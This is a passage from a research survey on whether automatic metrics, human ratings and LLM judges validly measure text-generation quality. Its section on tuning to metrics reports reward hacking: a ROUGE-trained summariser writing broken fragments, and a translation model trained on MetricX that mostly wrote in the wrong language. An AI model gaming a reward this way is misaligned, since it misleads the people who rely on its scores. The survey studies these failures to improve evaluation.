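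| Task | Agreement with validation by human ratings |
|---|---|
| Answering questions in Czech | 0.78 to 0.96 |
| Answering questions in English (MOCHA dataset) | 0.21 to 0.87 |
| Translation, Czech to Ukrainian | 0.79 to 0.95 |
| Translation, English to Czech | 0.28 to 0.49 |
| Translation, English to Icelandic | 0.27 to 0.51 |

The high figure for Ukrainian is partly an artefact of the standard ROUGE program, which discards Cyrillic letters. ROUGE therefore did badly by both methods, which made the two lists agree more closely. The lists also cover only seven metrics, each in several settings, so they hold less independent information than their length suggests. For summaries, the result depended heavily on which model damaged the texts, and was 0.83 for one model and 0.04 for another.

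Eigler and colleagues attribute the low figure for English to Czech to the quality of the systems, which are all good and therefore hard to rank. This fits the outlier problem in the correlation studies. Telling a paraphrase from a severe hallucination is like telling a working system from a broken one, and a metric's success at it is weak evidence that the metric can choose between two competent translations. Answers to factual questions are more often plainly right or wrong, so artificial errors resemble real ones more closely in question answering.

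### Documents assembled from several translators

All these alterations damage a sentence or a short text. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, left every sentence intact but damaged the document as a whole. They took Korean translations of 23 English documents by nine systems and a human translator, and assembled mixed versions in which successive passages came from different systems. Names, terms and levels of politeness could then change from one passage to the next. Three readers compared matching excerpts and picked the unmixed one as the work of a single translator in 87.3% of trials.

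The scores hardly moved, and all 14 automatic metrics ranked the systems in the same order whether their passages appeared in mixed or unmixed documents. Six of the metrics score one passage at a time, so they give a passage the same score whatever surrounds it. The other eight use more of the document but did no better.

Ten professional translators also rated the passages with the whole document in view, marking errors and giving each passage a score out of 100. Unmixed documents averaged 86.1 and mixed ones 86.9. Neither the ratings nor the metrics reflected the inconsistency, so correlating them could not have revealed the problem. Every metric agreed more closely with the translators' ranking of systems on the mixed documents than on the unmixed ones. Kim and colleagues blame the rating procedure, which asks for a score per passage and has no place to record that the passages don't fit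 together.

Their result covers one language pair and one rating procedure, and two literary works supplied 44.6% of the ratings. Mixing also creates only inconsistency between passages, not the errors that a single system makes across sentences, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person.

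## What happens when systems are tuned to raise a score

Researchers who damage texts on purpose can test only for the faults they think of. Tuning a system to a metric searches more widely, because it favours any output that scores higher, including kinds nobody expected. If the score measures quality, the outputs should get better as it rises. Cronbach and Meehl counted the effects of coaching as evidence about a test. If coaching raises pupils' marks but not their ability, the marks depend partly on something else, and the same reasoning applies to tuning a system to a metric.

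### Three ways to tune a system

In reinforcement learning, the system generates several outputs for an input, the metric scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make the high-scoring outputs more likely. After many rounds, the system may write kinds of text it never wrote before.

In best-of-N selection, the system generates N candidates and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the system itself. New texts have no reference, so the metric must score each candidate against the source alone. Translation researchers call this quality estimation.

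Minimum Bayes risk decoding also picks from a set of candidates, but it uses the other candidates as stand-ins for references. With a metric $u$ and a set of candidates $C$, the method returns

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C} \; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y' \in C} u(y, y')$$

which is the candidate most similar, on average, to the rest. Suppose eight of ten candidates say that a drug did not reduce deaths and two say that it did. A metric that registers the difference will favour one of the eight, while a metric that barely notices "not" may favour either version.

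Selecting the best-scoring of several candidates is a safer way to tune than reinforcement learning, as a simple model shows. Suppose that, across one system's candidates, score and quality are jointly normal with correlation $r$. The best-scoring of N candidates then has an expected quality $r \cdot m_N$ standard deviations above the average, where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. For eight candidates $m_N$ is 1.42, so selection raises expected quality by 1.42 standard deviations with a perfect metric and by 0.43 with a metric where $r = 0.3$. Selection with a weak metric loses most of the possible gain, but it still improves expected quality as long as $r$ is positive. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a gain, because $r$ can fall to zero or below as the system changes.

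### Training on BLEU and ROUGE

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a system trained first to predict human translations word by word, then by reinforcement learning on a variant of BLEU. The second stage raised BLEU slightly but did not improve human ratings. This is weak evidence against BLEU, since raters may not notice a small gain. Lavie and colleagues later estimated that raters can be expected to notice a difference of about three BLEU points or more.

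The result for summaries was worse. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus and colleagues (2017) trained one model on ROUGE alone. People then rated summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance, without knowing which model had written them. The ROUGE-trained model had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores of all their models, but raters found its summaries the least readable. Its most common fault was a run of short, broken-off sentences at the end. ROUGE gives credit for a matched word even in an incomplete sentence, so a fragment containing a likely match can add to the score. He and colleagues had exposed the same weakness by cutting off the ends of summaries.

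Paulus and colleagues also trained a model on a mixture of the ROUGE reward and ordinary word prediction. It scored higher on ROUGE than the model trained only on word prediction, and people rated it best for both readability and relevance. ROUGE therefore carried some information about quality that ordinary training had missed. Problems arose when nothing else in the training kept the model's prose normal.

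Later researchers built in that restraint from the start. *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment* (2018) kept the mixed training objective for readability, and added one reward that gives important words more weight and another based on an entailment model. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used reinforcement learning only to choose sentences from the article, and a separate model reworded them. In both studies, people preferred the new summaries to those of an earlier model for relevance and readability. The second study also excluded the purely ROUGE-trained model of Paulus and colleagues from its comparison because that model's summaries read so badly, despite their high ROUGE scores.

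### ROUGE against human preference

These experiments compare training on ROUGE with ordinary training. To test whether ROUGE measures what readers want, researchers need to optimise for ROUGE and for readers' preferences separately, then see which gives better summaries. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made this comparison in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which treated both ROUGE and the reference summaries as rough proxies for quality.

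They first collected a large set of human judgements on posts from Reddit. People saw two summaries of a post and chose the better one. The researchers then trained a reward model, which takes a post $x$ and a summary $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

averaged over all the comparisons. If the chosen summary scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. The model therefore learns to give higher numbers to summaries of the kind that people choose. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to make a summariser score well on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting from the original summariser:

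$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ is the probability the original summariser gives the summary, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability after tuning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty serves the same purpose as the ordinary training that Paulus and colleagues combined with ROUGE.

People judged summaries optimised for the reward model to be better than summaries optimised for ROUGE. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports that on the Reddit posts people also preferred the tuned model's summaries to the reference summaries in 61% of comparisons. ROUGE cannot measure this improvement, because a summary has to differ from its reference to be better than it. The tuned model's summaries of news articles were also nearly as good as the human references,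 although it had no training on news.

The comparison was not quite even, because the reward model had learned from the same sort of judgement later used for the evaluation. This advantage is fair if the question is what readers want, but the result concerns preference rather than accuracy, since a reader who picks the better of two summaries may miss an invented detail.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) argues that a reward model of this kind is a learned metric under another name. The paper tested CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, on difficult pairs of translations from a benchmark for reward models. CometKiwi was about as good as the best reward models at picking the translation that people had rated higher on German, and better on Chinese.

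### Learned metrics as the target

Early results on decoding with learned metrics are mixed. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2022) showed that minimum Bayes risk decoding with the learned metric BLEURT produced translations that professional raters scored higher than the system's usual output, even though the translations had lower BLEU scores. Amrhein and Sennrich used the same decoding method that year to look for weaknesses in COMET and found that COMET was not sensitive enough to wrong numbers and names. Retraining it on artificial examples of such errors did not fully solve the problem.

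Reinforcement learning can turn a metric's weakness into a severe failure in the model. *Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaMAX, an open translation model, with MetricX as the only reward and without references. MetricX scores translations from −25 to 0 and does not check which language they are in. It gave fluent Korean output a score of −2.36, close to the maximum, when the prompt had asked for Chinese. After training, 92% of the model's outputs were in the wrong language.

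| Reward in training | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.7% | 83 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and a language check | 4.0% | 79 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX, a language check and word alignment | 4.4% | 65 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

(The reference translations averaged 62 tokens. The spBLEU and XCOMET figures are for translation out of seven languages, and XCOMET, another learned metric, counts any output in the wrong language as the worst possible.)

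The language check gives an output the minimum reward if a language identifier finds it in the wrong language. With only this check, XCOMET rose by five points while spBLEU fell by more than three, because the model padded its translations with content not in the source. The word-alignment reward matches source words with translation words and penalises additions and omissions. It brought the translations close to the references in length and raised spBLEU above its starting value.

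People then compared the fully repaired model with the original. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the new translations in 42% of cases and the old ones in 24%. From English to Kannada, they preferred the new ones in 51% and the old ones in 10%. The rest were ties. A learned metric can thus be a useful target if other checks catch the faults it doesn't penalize, though Liu and colleagues could add checks only for faults that had already shown up in training.

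Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues report another success in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation* (2025). Their method, Direct Quality Optimization, uses a quality estimation metric in place of human preferences to tune a multilingual translation model. Translation improved in all the model's languages, even when they tuned it on only some of them, and human evaluation confirmed the gains.

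Studies without human evaluation are harder to interpret. *When Metrics Reward the Worst Translations* (2026) trained a translation model for social media posts using a model judge's scores as the reward, and reports consistent gains on two test sets according to two other model judges, GLM-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because neither supplied the reward, the gains can't come only from exploiting flaws unique to the reward model. But language models may share biases, such as favoring a certain style, so tuning to one judge could raise the others' scores without making the translations better for readers.

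### The metric ranking and the human ranking of 2025

WMT's 2025 campaign included systems with and without such tuning. Before the human ratings were ready, the organisers published an automatic ranking that, for most language pairs, combined five scores. These came from two model judges (GPT-4.1 and Command A), two learned metrics that can use a reference translation (MetricX and XCOMET), and CometKiwi, which uses the source but no reference. The organisers rescaled each score, averaged the five, and rescaled the average to run from 1 for the best system to the number of systems for the worst. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that some entrants had optimised their systems for these metrics, and that combining several might not help because learned metrics tend to agree with one another.

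Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with seven billion parameters, ranked first on automatic metrics in 15 of the 16 language pairs that people later rated. Its developers had trained it by reinforcement learning on scores from a larger version of XCOMET and a model judge. In the human ratings for those 15 pairs, it had the highest average score among the machine systems only for English to Korean, and its median position was fourth. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group in 14 pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

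| Language pair | Automatic rank, Shy-hunyuan-MT | Automatic rank, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human score, Shy-hunyuan-MT | Human score, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese | 1.0 | 4.0 | 88.2 | 83.8 |
| English to Czech | 1.0 | 3.4 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English to Russian | 1.0 | 4.4 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
| English to Japanese | 1.0 | 2.5 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 1.0 | 1.8 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
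| English to Egyptian Arabic | 1.0 | 5.8 | 3.2 | 60.6 |

The separate scores for English to Czech suggest that the learned metrics led the automatic ranking astray. GPT-4.1 gave Gemini 91.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 89.4, the same order as the human raters, and Command A scored the two almost equally. All three learned metrics favoured Shy-hunyuan-MT, XCOMET by 0.639 to 0.574. One would expect this if training on XCOMET had also raised Shy-hunyuan-MT's scores on related metrics. Kocmi and colleagues offer the training as a possible cause, and note that other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose among candidates, also dropped in the human ranking.

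Tuning does not explain the whole gap. In Egyptian Arabic, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead, an error that a metric with no information about the target language is likely to miss. Some systems with much lower automatic ranks got human scores there as low as Shy-hunyuan-MT's. The tuning also did not evidently make the model bad, since it was still the best system in ten language pairs among those with open weights and at most 20 billion parameters. Although its automatic scores overstated its lead over larger models, the training may still have improved it.

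The automatic ranking also determined which systems people rated, usually 18 per language pair, so a good system with low metric scores could be left out. For 2026, WMT planned to have people rate every entry except obvious outliers.

The 2025 ratings also allow a test of best-of-N selection. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took eight systems' translations of each of about 200 passages per language pair and checked how often a scorer picked the one with the highest human rating. Random selection would pick it about 12.5% of the time. The learned metrics picked it between 11% and 18% of the time for Chinese and Russian. GPT-5.4, which compared the translations two at a time and in both orders, picked it 20% of the time for Chinese and 36% for Russian.

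Noise in the ratings lowers all these figures. In the same campaign, two annotators' scores for the same translations correlated at only 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.36 for English to Russian. Some of the systems had also been tuned on learned metrics, which narrows the differences those metrics can detect. Still, the test suggests that developers will now use model judges for selection, as Wu and colleagues did for their 2026 entry. A ranking based on model judges would then have the same problem that learned metrics had in 2025.

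### Comparing systems that nobody tuned to the score

A metric that fails as a target may still be a fair basis for comparing systems that nobody tuned to it. The ROUGE-trained summariser of Paulus and colleagues wrote broken sentences because its training rewarded whatever raised ROUGE. There is no particular reason to expect such text from summarisers with ordinary training, and correlation studies can test how well ROUGE ranks them. The 2025 translation results fit this, since COMET-22 matched BLEU once Lavie and colleagues left out the systems that developers had probably tuned to learned metrics.

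A metric that would make a poor tuning target can still help detect the effects of tuning to another metric. In the LLaMAX experiment, the padding showed up as a fall in spBLEU even as XCOMET rose. Liu and colleagues expected the learned metrics to be inflated, so they used spBLEU to set the weight of the word-alignment reward. Their final spBLEU score slightly favours their method because they picked the weight that raised it most.

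Developers who never train on a metric usually still tune to it a little. Someone who builds twenty versions of a summariser and publishes the one with the highest ROUGE has done best-of-N selection on whole systems. If they use the same test set to choose the version and to report its score, part of the reported gain is luck. Reporting the score on a separate test set removes the luck, but the selection still favours whatever wording habits ROUGE rewards.

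## Whether human ratings and model judges tell one quality from another

Any study that correlates a metric with human ratings assumes that the ratings are valid. Suppose raters are asked to rate a summary's coherence but instead rate how much they like it. A metric that agrees with them then measures general appeal. Agreement between the raters doesn't rule this out, because several people can share a general impression. One check is whether their ratings for one quality differ from their ratings for another.

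### The multitrait-multimethod table

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave psychologists a way to check whether scores distinguish one trait from another. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates every set of scores with every other. For generated text, the traits are qualities such as coherence and relevance, and the methods can be different raters or different metrics.

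Xiao and colleagues built such a table from the three experts' ratings of Fabbri and colleagues' 1,700 summaries. Each expert rated four qualities (coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance), which gives 12 sets of scores. The extract below covers two experts and two qualities. Each off-diagonal entry is Kendall's $\tau$ across the 17 systems.

| | Coherence, expert 1 | Coherence, expert 2 | Relevance, expert 1 | Relevance, expert 2 |
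|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence, expert 1 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Coherence, expert 2 | | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Relevance, expert 1 | | | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Relevance, expert 2 | | | | 0.98 |

The table is read in four steps:

1. The diagonal holds the reliability of each set of scores, here Cronbach's alpha over the 100 articles. Low values would make the rest of the table meaningless, but these are high.
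2. Two experts' ratings of the same quality should correlate strongly. They do, at 0.79 for coherence and 0.79 for relevance.
3. One expert's ratings of two different qualities should correlate clearly less than that. If they correlate more, the scores depend more on who is rating than on what they are rating. Here the values are 0.71 and 0.65.
4. One expert's coherence ratings and another's relevance ratings have neither the rater nor the quality in common, so they should correlate least. Here the values are 0.56 and 0.74.

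The three experts' ratings correlated with one another at 0.69 to 0.81 for coherence and 0.72 to 0.79 for relevance. Each expert's own coherence and relevance ratings correlated almost as highly, at 0.65 to 0.71. The 17 systems form 136 pairs, and reversing one pair changes $\tau$ by about 0.015, so the gap between 0.65 and 0.69 is equivalent to reversing about three pairs. The experts did separate coherence from consistency, since no expert's ratings of those two correlated above 0.41.

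Experts' coherence and relevance ratings may correlate because of a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression affects every mark. But a private impression should raise the correlation within one expert's ratings more than the correlation between experts. The two ratings correlate at 0.67 on average within an expert and 0.65 between experts, so private impressions explain little. The ratings can't show whether the systems that chose the important content also wrote connected text, or whether all three experts took the two criteria to mean much the same thing.

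Fluency did worse by Campbell and Fiske's standard. Expert 1's fluency ratings correlated at 0.53 and 0.63 with the other experts' fluency ratings, but at 0.74 and 0.72 with those experts' relevance ratings. The scale probably left too little room to show differences in fluency, since the statistical model Xiao and colleagues fitted implies that each expert gave the top mark to at least about four in five summaries.

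That model is a factor analysis, which explains many sets of scores by a few unobserved factors. Each set of scores $X_j$ is a weighted sum of the factors plus a remainder of its own:

$$X_j = \lambda_{j1} f_1 + \dots + \lambda_{jK} f_K + U_j$$

The weights $\lambda$, called loadings, are estimated from the correlations between scores. (For marks from 1 to 5, another step converts the sum into a mark.) Xiao and colleagues assumed four factors, one for each quality, and let each of the 12 sets load only on its own. This model fitted the data well, so the experts were not simply giving one overall mark four times. But the factors for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.86, while the other pairs correlated at 0.51 to 0.68. A metric that follows the experts' coherence ratings will therefore also look like a good measure of relevance. Xiao and colleagues recommend reviewing the definitions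 and the instructions to raters, and checking whether the test set contains enough summaries that are good in one of these two qualities and poor in the other.

### Undefined criteria and assertive answers

Fabbri and colleagues at least defined their four qualities. In 2020, Howcroft and colleagues reviewed twenty years of human evaluation in text generation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) reports that they found inconsistent or missing definitions of criteria and vague instructions to annotators. Two papers that both report "fluency" may therefore have measured different things.

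Even a defined criterion can change when other researchers reuse the ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues compared three papers that tested model judges against Fabbri and colleagues' fluency ratings. Fabbri and colleagues had defined fluency as whether individual sentences are well written and grammatical. One paper used its own definition, which covers spelling, punctuation and word choice, and a scale from 1 to 3. Another kept the original wording but labelled the lowest mark "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. The third gave no definition. The judges also saw one or two summaries at a time, while the human raters had seen five together. A low correlation in such a test may mean only that the people and the model answered different questions.

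Clear definitions don't guarantee separate judgements either. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check 900 texts, most of them by language models, for ten kinds of error, such as factual errors, repetition and irrelevance. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed an answer that the same model had written to a different request. Such an answer is irrelevant but no more likely to contain a false claim, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers marked these answers down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them. Unlike the correlations between the experts' ratings, this is direct evidence of a halo effect, because only the match between request and answer had changed.

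Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of raters give the same texts an overall score from 1 to 5, then estimated how much each kind of error lowered that score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. An overall score can therefore rise while accuracy falls.

The researchers then tested whether style affects judgements of fact. They added hidden instructions that made the models write assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Across the answers, assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality ratings. That correlation alone doesn't prove bias, because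 good answers may sound more assertive, but the comparison with the researchers' checks doesn't depend on the correlation. However, the researchers who did the checks expected the effect, and they checked only 300 examples per kind of error.

Assertive wording sways crowdworkers in the same direction, so a metric trained or validated on their ratings would learn to give confident prose higher scores. High agreement between the crowdworkers would not expose the problem.

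### Adequacy and fluency in translation ratings

Translation evaluations often combine two qualities in one human score. Under the MQM error-marking scheme, the total penalty includes both adequacy errors, which distort the meaning, and fluency errors, which make the text ungrammatical or unnatural. The quality that varies more between systems mostly determines the ranking. Suppose three systems average 1, 2 and 3 penalty points for adequacy and 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 for fluency. Their totals are 1.9, 2.7 and 3.5, so ranking the systems by total gives the same order as adequacy and the opposite order from fluency.

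Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, separated adequacy penalties from fluency penalties in five WMT datasets from 2023 and 2024. Adequacy and fluency ranked 26% to 33% of system pairs in opposite orders, and a single score can match only one of them on such a pair. The variance between systems averaged 0.36 for adequacy and 0.12 for fluency, so the total penalty ranked 96% of pairs in the same order as adequacy and 76% in the same order as fluency.

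Metrics that respond mainly to adequacy have an advantage when they are judged by agreement with total human scores. Shayegh and colleagues trained one metric on adequacy errors only and an otherwise identical one on all errors. The adequacy-only metric agreed with the total human score on 88.1% of system pairs, compared with 86.2% for the other.

Part of the imbalance comes from the choice of systems, which may differ a lot in adequacy and little in fluency. To reduce this effect, the researchers assembled artificial systems from the real translations. They gave one system the most adequate translation of each passage, another the next most adequate, and so on, then built a further set by ranking the translations for fluency. On the real systems, the learned metric CometKiwi XXL had ranked first of 13 scorers, and the researchers' own version of MetricX, trained on all errors, had ranked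 seventh. On the artificial systems, CometKiwi fell to seventh and their MetricX rose to third. The adequacy-only metric came first, so changing the systems didn't fully remove the preference for adequacy. The MQM scoring itself may penalise errors of meaning more heavily than errors of fluency.

*Mind Which Bird You Favour*, which shares an author with that study, criticises the artificial systems as unrepresentative. Ranking translations passage by passage makes each artificial system's quality unnaturally even, which distorts significance tests. The paper keeps the real systems and gives them unequal weights instead. It describes the balance by

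$$\beta = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_f}$$

where $\sigma^2_a$ and $\sigma^2_f$ are the weighted variances of the systems' adequacy and fluency penalties. Variances of 0.36 and 0.12 give a $\beta$ of 0.75. The user picks a target, and an algorithm finds the weights that reach it while staying as close to equal as possible. Very unequal weights are a warning, because the result then rests on a few systems.

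For Chinese to English in 2023, versions of MetricX and xCOMET swapped places in the ranking as $\beta$ changed. For English to German in 2024, their order hardly changed. The balance between adequacy and fluency matters in only some datasets, and it isn't the main reason metric rankings are unstable, since removing systems at random also changes them. The paper suggests that users write a few pairs of translations, one slightly more adequate and the other slightly more fluent, and choose the one they prefer in each pair. They can then adjust $\beta$ until the evaluation favours metrics that score their preferred translations higher.

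### Naming the criterion in the prompt

BLEU can't score fluency separately from adequacy, but a researcher can give a model judge a separate prompt for each quality. Model judges have also agreed with people better than overlap metrics have in many tests, including WMT's 2026 campaign.

Ryan and colleagues tested judges on both familiar tasks and tasks without established metrics. For each task, they used separate data to choose the best of up to 48 existing metrics, then compared it with a plain judge given the human raters' original instructions. They also tested their own method, in which a model writes candidate criteria and a regression on fewer than 100 human ratings selects and weights these criteria along with existing metrics. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ with human feedback.

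| Task | Best existing metric | Plain judge, GPT-4o-mini | Plain judge, Qwen3-32B | Generated criteria, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Product descriptions | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Code suggestions | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Travel plans | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The plain judges did much better than existing metrics on travel plans but worse on code suggestions. The margins of error are wide, especially for travel plans, where they reach 0.19 for a plain judge. The judges with explicit, weighted criteria had the highest correlation on every task, though some of their leads are too small to mean much.

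*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) gives stronger evidence for model judges on exam questions. Small, cheap models gave nearly the same marks as expensive ones when they had a rubric with an official answer and points for each part. The choice of judge accounted for 0.2% of the variation in scores, and the researchers found no bias towards long answers or towards models from the judge's own family. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges agreed less. Nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer, so the result applies to questions with a known answer and is little evidence about how well models judge coherence.

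### Whether the scores follow the named criterion

Xiao and colleagues analysed 16 kinds of automatic metric on the summaries, including G-Eval, a judge that asks a GPT model to reason before giving a mark. They began with reliability, because a score whose noise exceeds the differences between systems can't separate anything. Rearranging the definition of reliability gives the typical size of the random error:

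$$\sigma_E = \sigma_X \sqrt{1 - \rho^2_{XT}}$$

For METEOR, the standard deviation of the systems' average scores was 0.38 and the reliability was 0.966, so the error is $0.38 \times \sqrt{0.034}$, or about 0.07. These scores are rescaled, so the 0.07 doesn't apply to METEOR figures in published papers. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a difference below 0.07 between two systems is of little interest. That threshold is lenient because both scores contain error, which makes the error of their difference $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 0.10. The usual 95% standard would require a gap of about 0.19.

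G-Eval could also give the same text different marks on different runs, and its scores were less stable with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4. Averaging several runs reduces this problem but can't fix a prompt that measures the wrong quality. To check for that, the next table compares G-Eval's scores with experts' ratings. The rows give the criterion in G-Eval's prompt, with GPT-4 as the model, and the columns give the experts' ratings.

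| Criterion in the prompt | Coherence ratings | Consistency ratings | Fluency ratings | Relevance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Consistency | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Fluency | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Relevance | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

If each prompt measured its own criterion, the highest number in each row would be on the diagonal, as it is for consistency and relevance. The coherence score agrees better with the experts' fluency and relevance ratings than with their coherence ratings, and the fluency score agrees best with relevance. G-Eval's scores for coherence and relevance correlated at 0.90, against 0.69 for the experts' scores. With only 17 systems, the gap between 0.65 and 0.75 amounts to about seven of the 136 pairs of systems, so the exact order within a row is uncertain. SummaQA, an older metric that has a model answer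 questions about the article from the summary, responded only to consistency. Xiao and colleagues therefore consider it preferable for measuring consistency, although G-Eval correlated slightly better with the experts' consistency ratings.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested model judges by damaging one quality of a text at a time. They wrote 18 kinds of alteration, and 40 annotators judged which qualities each one should affect. When an alteration made a summary contradict its source, GPT-3.5 lowered the non-contradiction score by 3.68 points, as it should. It also lowered the fluency score by 2.80 and the grammar score by 2.78, although the altered sentences were as grammatical as before. Deleting a sentence lowered the informativeness score by only 0.11. GPT-4 detected more of the intended damage but also lowered the scores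 of more qualities that had not changed.

More detailed definitions and instructions to consider only the named criterion hardly helped. Scores stayed similar when the prompt named a quality without defining it, so the model may have relied on the meaning it had already learned for the word. Both models are old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones. The design is still a better test of discriminant validity than a correlation, because it doesn't depend on whether real systems that are good in one respect are also good in another.

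Scoring each quality in a separate request reduces the problem. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English and measured the halo left among the sub-scores after allowing for the quality of the essays. Separate requests halved it. A first comparison suggested that the models showed at least as much halo as trained human raters. In a second comparison, on the same essays and scales, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater. Researchers should therefore compare model judges with human raters before treating halo as a fault specific to models.

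Correlation also doesn't measure how harshly a judge marks. All 12 judges correlated with the human marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the average marks of the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on the Portuguese essays' scale of 0 to 1,000. A student near the pass mark could pass with one and fail with the other. Replacing a model with another version moved the marks by up to 133 points. Repeating a request and averaging the results made a judge's marks more stable but no more accurate. Sunkavalli corrected most of the offset by comparing the judge's marks with human marks on 30 to 100 essays.

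Low correlation between a judge's scores for different qualities does not prove good judgement either. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), a study of feedback on students' work, people's ratings of several qualities were positively correlated, while the model's ratings of most pairs of qualities were almost uncorrelated. The model may have distinguished the qualities better than people did. It may also have missed real links between them, or given nearly every text the same mark on some of them, which would push the correlations towards zero.

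### Changes in meaning that leave the verdict the same

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judges on one criterion, whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. They made some harmless edits, such as reordering clauses, that should not change the verdict. Other edits changed what the claim asserts, and human annotators confirmed that these should change the verdict. Each judge gave a graded score, and the researchers chose the cut-off so that at least 90% of verdicts stayed the same after the harmless edits.

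At that setting, 94.5% of verdicts stayed the same after a harmless edit, but only 31.9% changed after an edit that should have changed them. A researcher who tested only for consistency would have rated these judges highly. A stricter requirement for stability also makes a judge less likely to change its verdict, so the 31.9% partly reflects the chosen cut-off. But the judges still missed some kinds of change more than others and, like the crowdworkers, had trouble with confident wording. When a claim said that a method "may improve performance in this basin", the judges responded more often to an edit that extended it to all basins than to one that said the method "substantially and consistently improves" performance. The gap averaged 12 percentage points and had the same direction for all seven judges.

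Chen and colleagues also examined the collections of human and other labels that researchers use to check judges. In five public collections, simple rules based only on surface features such as length matched 55% to 67% of the labels, where guessing between two answers would match 50%. In MT-Bench, a widely used collection of chatbot comparisons, the rules matched 67.4% of human votes. A judge can therefore agree with such labels fairly often without responding to the quality they are meant to record.

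### The argument over relying on judges

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that researchers have adopted model judges faster than they have validated them. Most support for judges comes from correlation with human ratings. If the ratings merge separate qualities or rest on undefined criteria, a judge can reproduce those faults and appear valid. Chehbouni and colleagues add that a judge's written explanation may look convincing without describing how it reached its score. They also warn that a judge may favour models from its own family.

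Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, collected published comparisons of model judges and people from 70 papers. The median correlation was moderately high for overall quality but near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, with large differences between studies. This is a problem for anyone who chose a model judge because its prompt can ask about those qualities by name.

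Disagreement among human raters may explain part of the shortfall, since agreement on fluency among Fabbri and colleagues' experts was only 0.40 to 0.63. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the studies Yang and colleagues collected used different correlation measures and tasks.

Chehbouni and colleagues think model judges could make evaluation more realistic and spare people from reading traumatic material, so they don't reject them outright. Defenders can add that the alternatives have similar faults, since an overlap metric gives one number for every quality and human raters also let one impression affect several ratings. The advantage of a judge is that researchers can cheaply test the prompt for each quality on texts where only that quality has changed. Chen and colleagues' results show why such a test has to include changes that should alter the verdict.

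## How published papers use the scores

Whether a gap between a score and the quality it is meant to measure does harm depends on what researchers claim when they report the score. Surveys of published papers count which metrics researchers report and what reasons they give, but they can't show whether a metric measures the quality it is cited for.

### Reasons for choosing a metric
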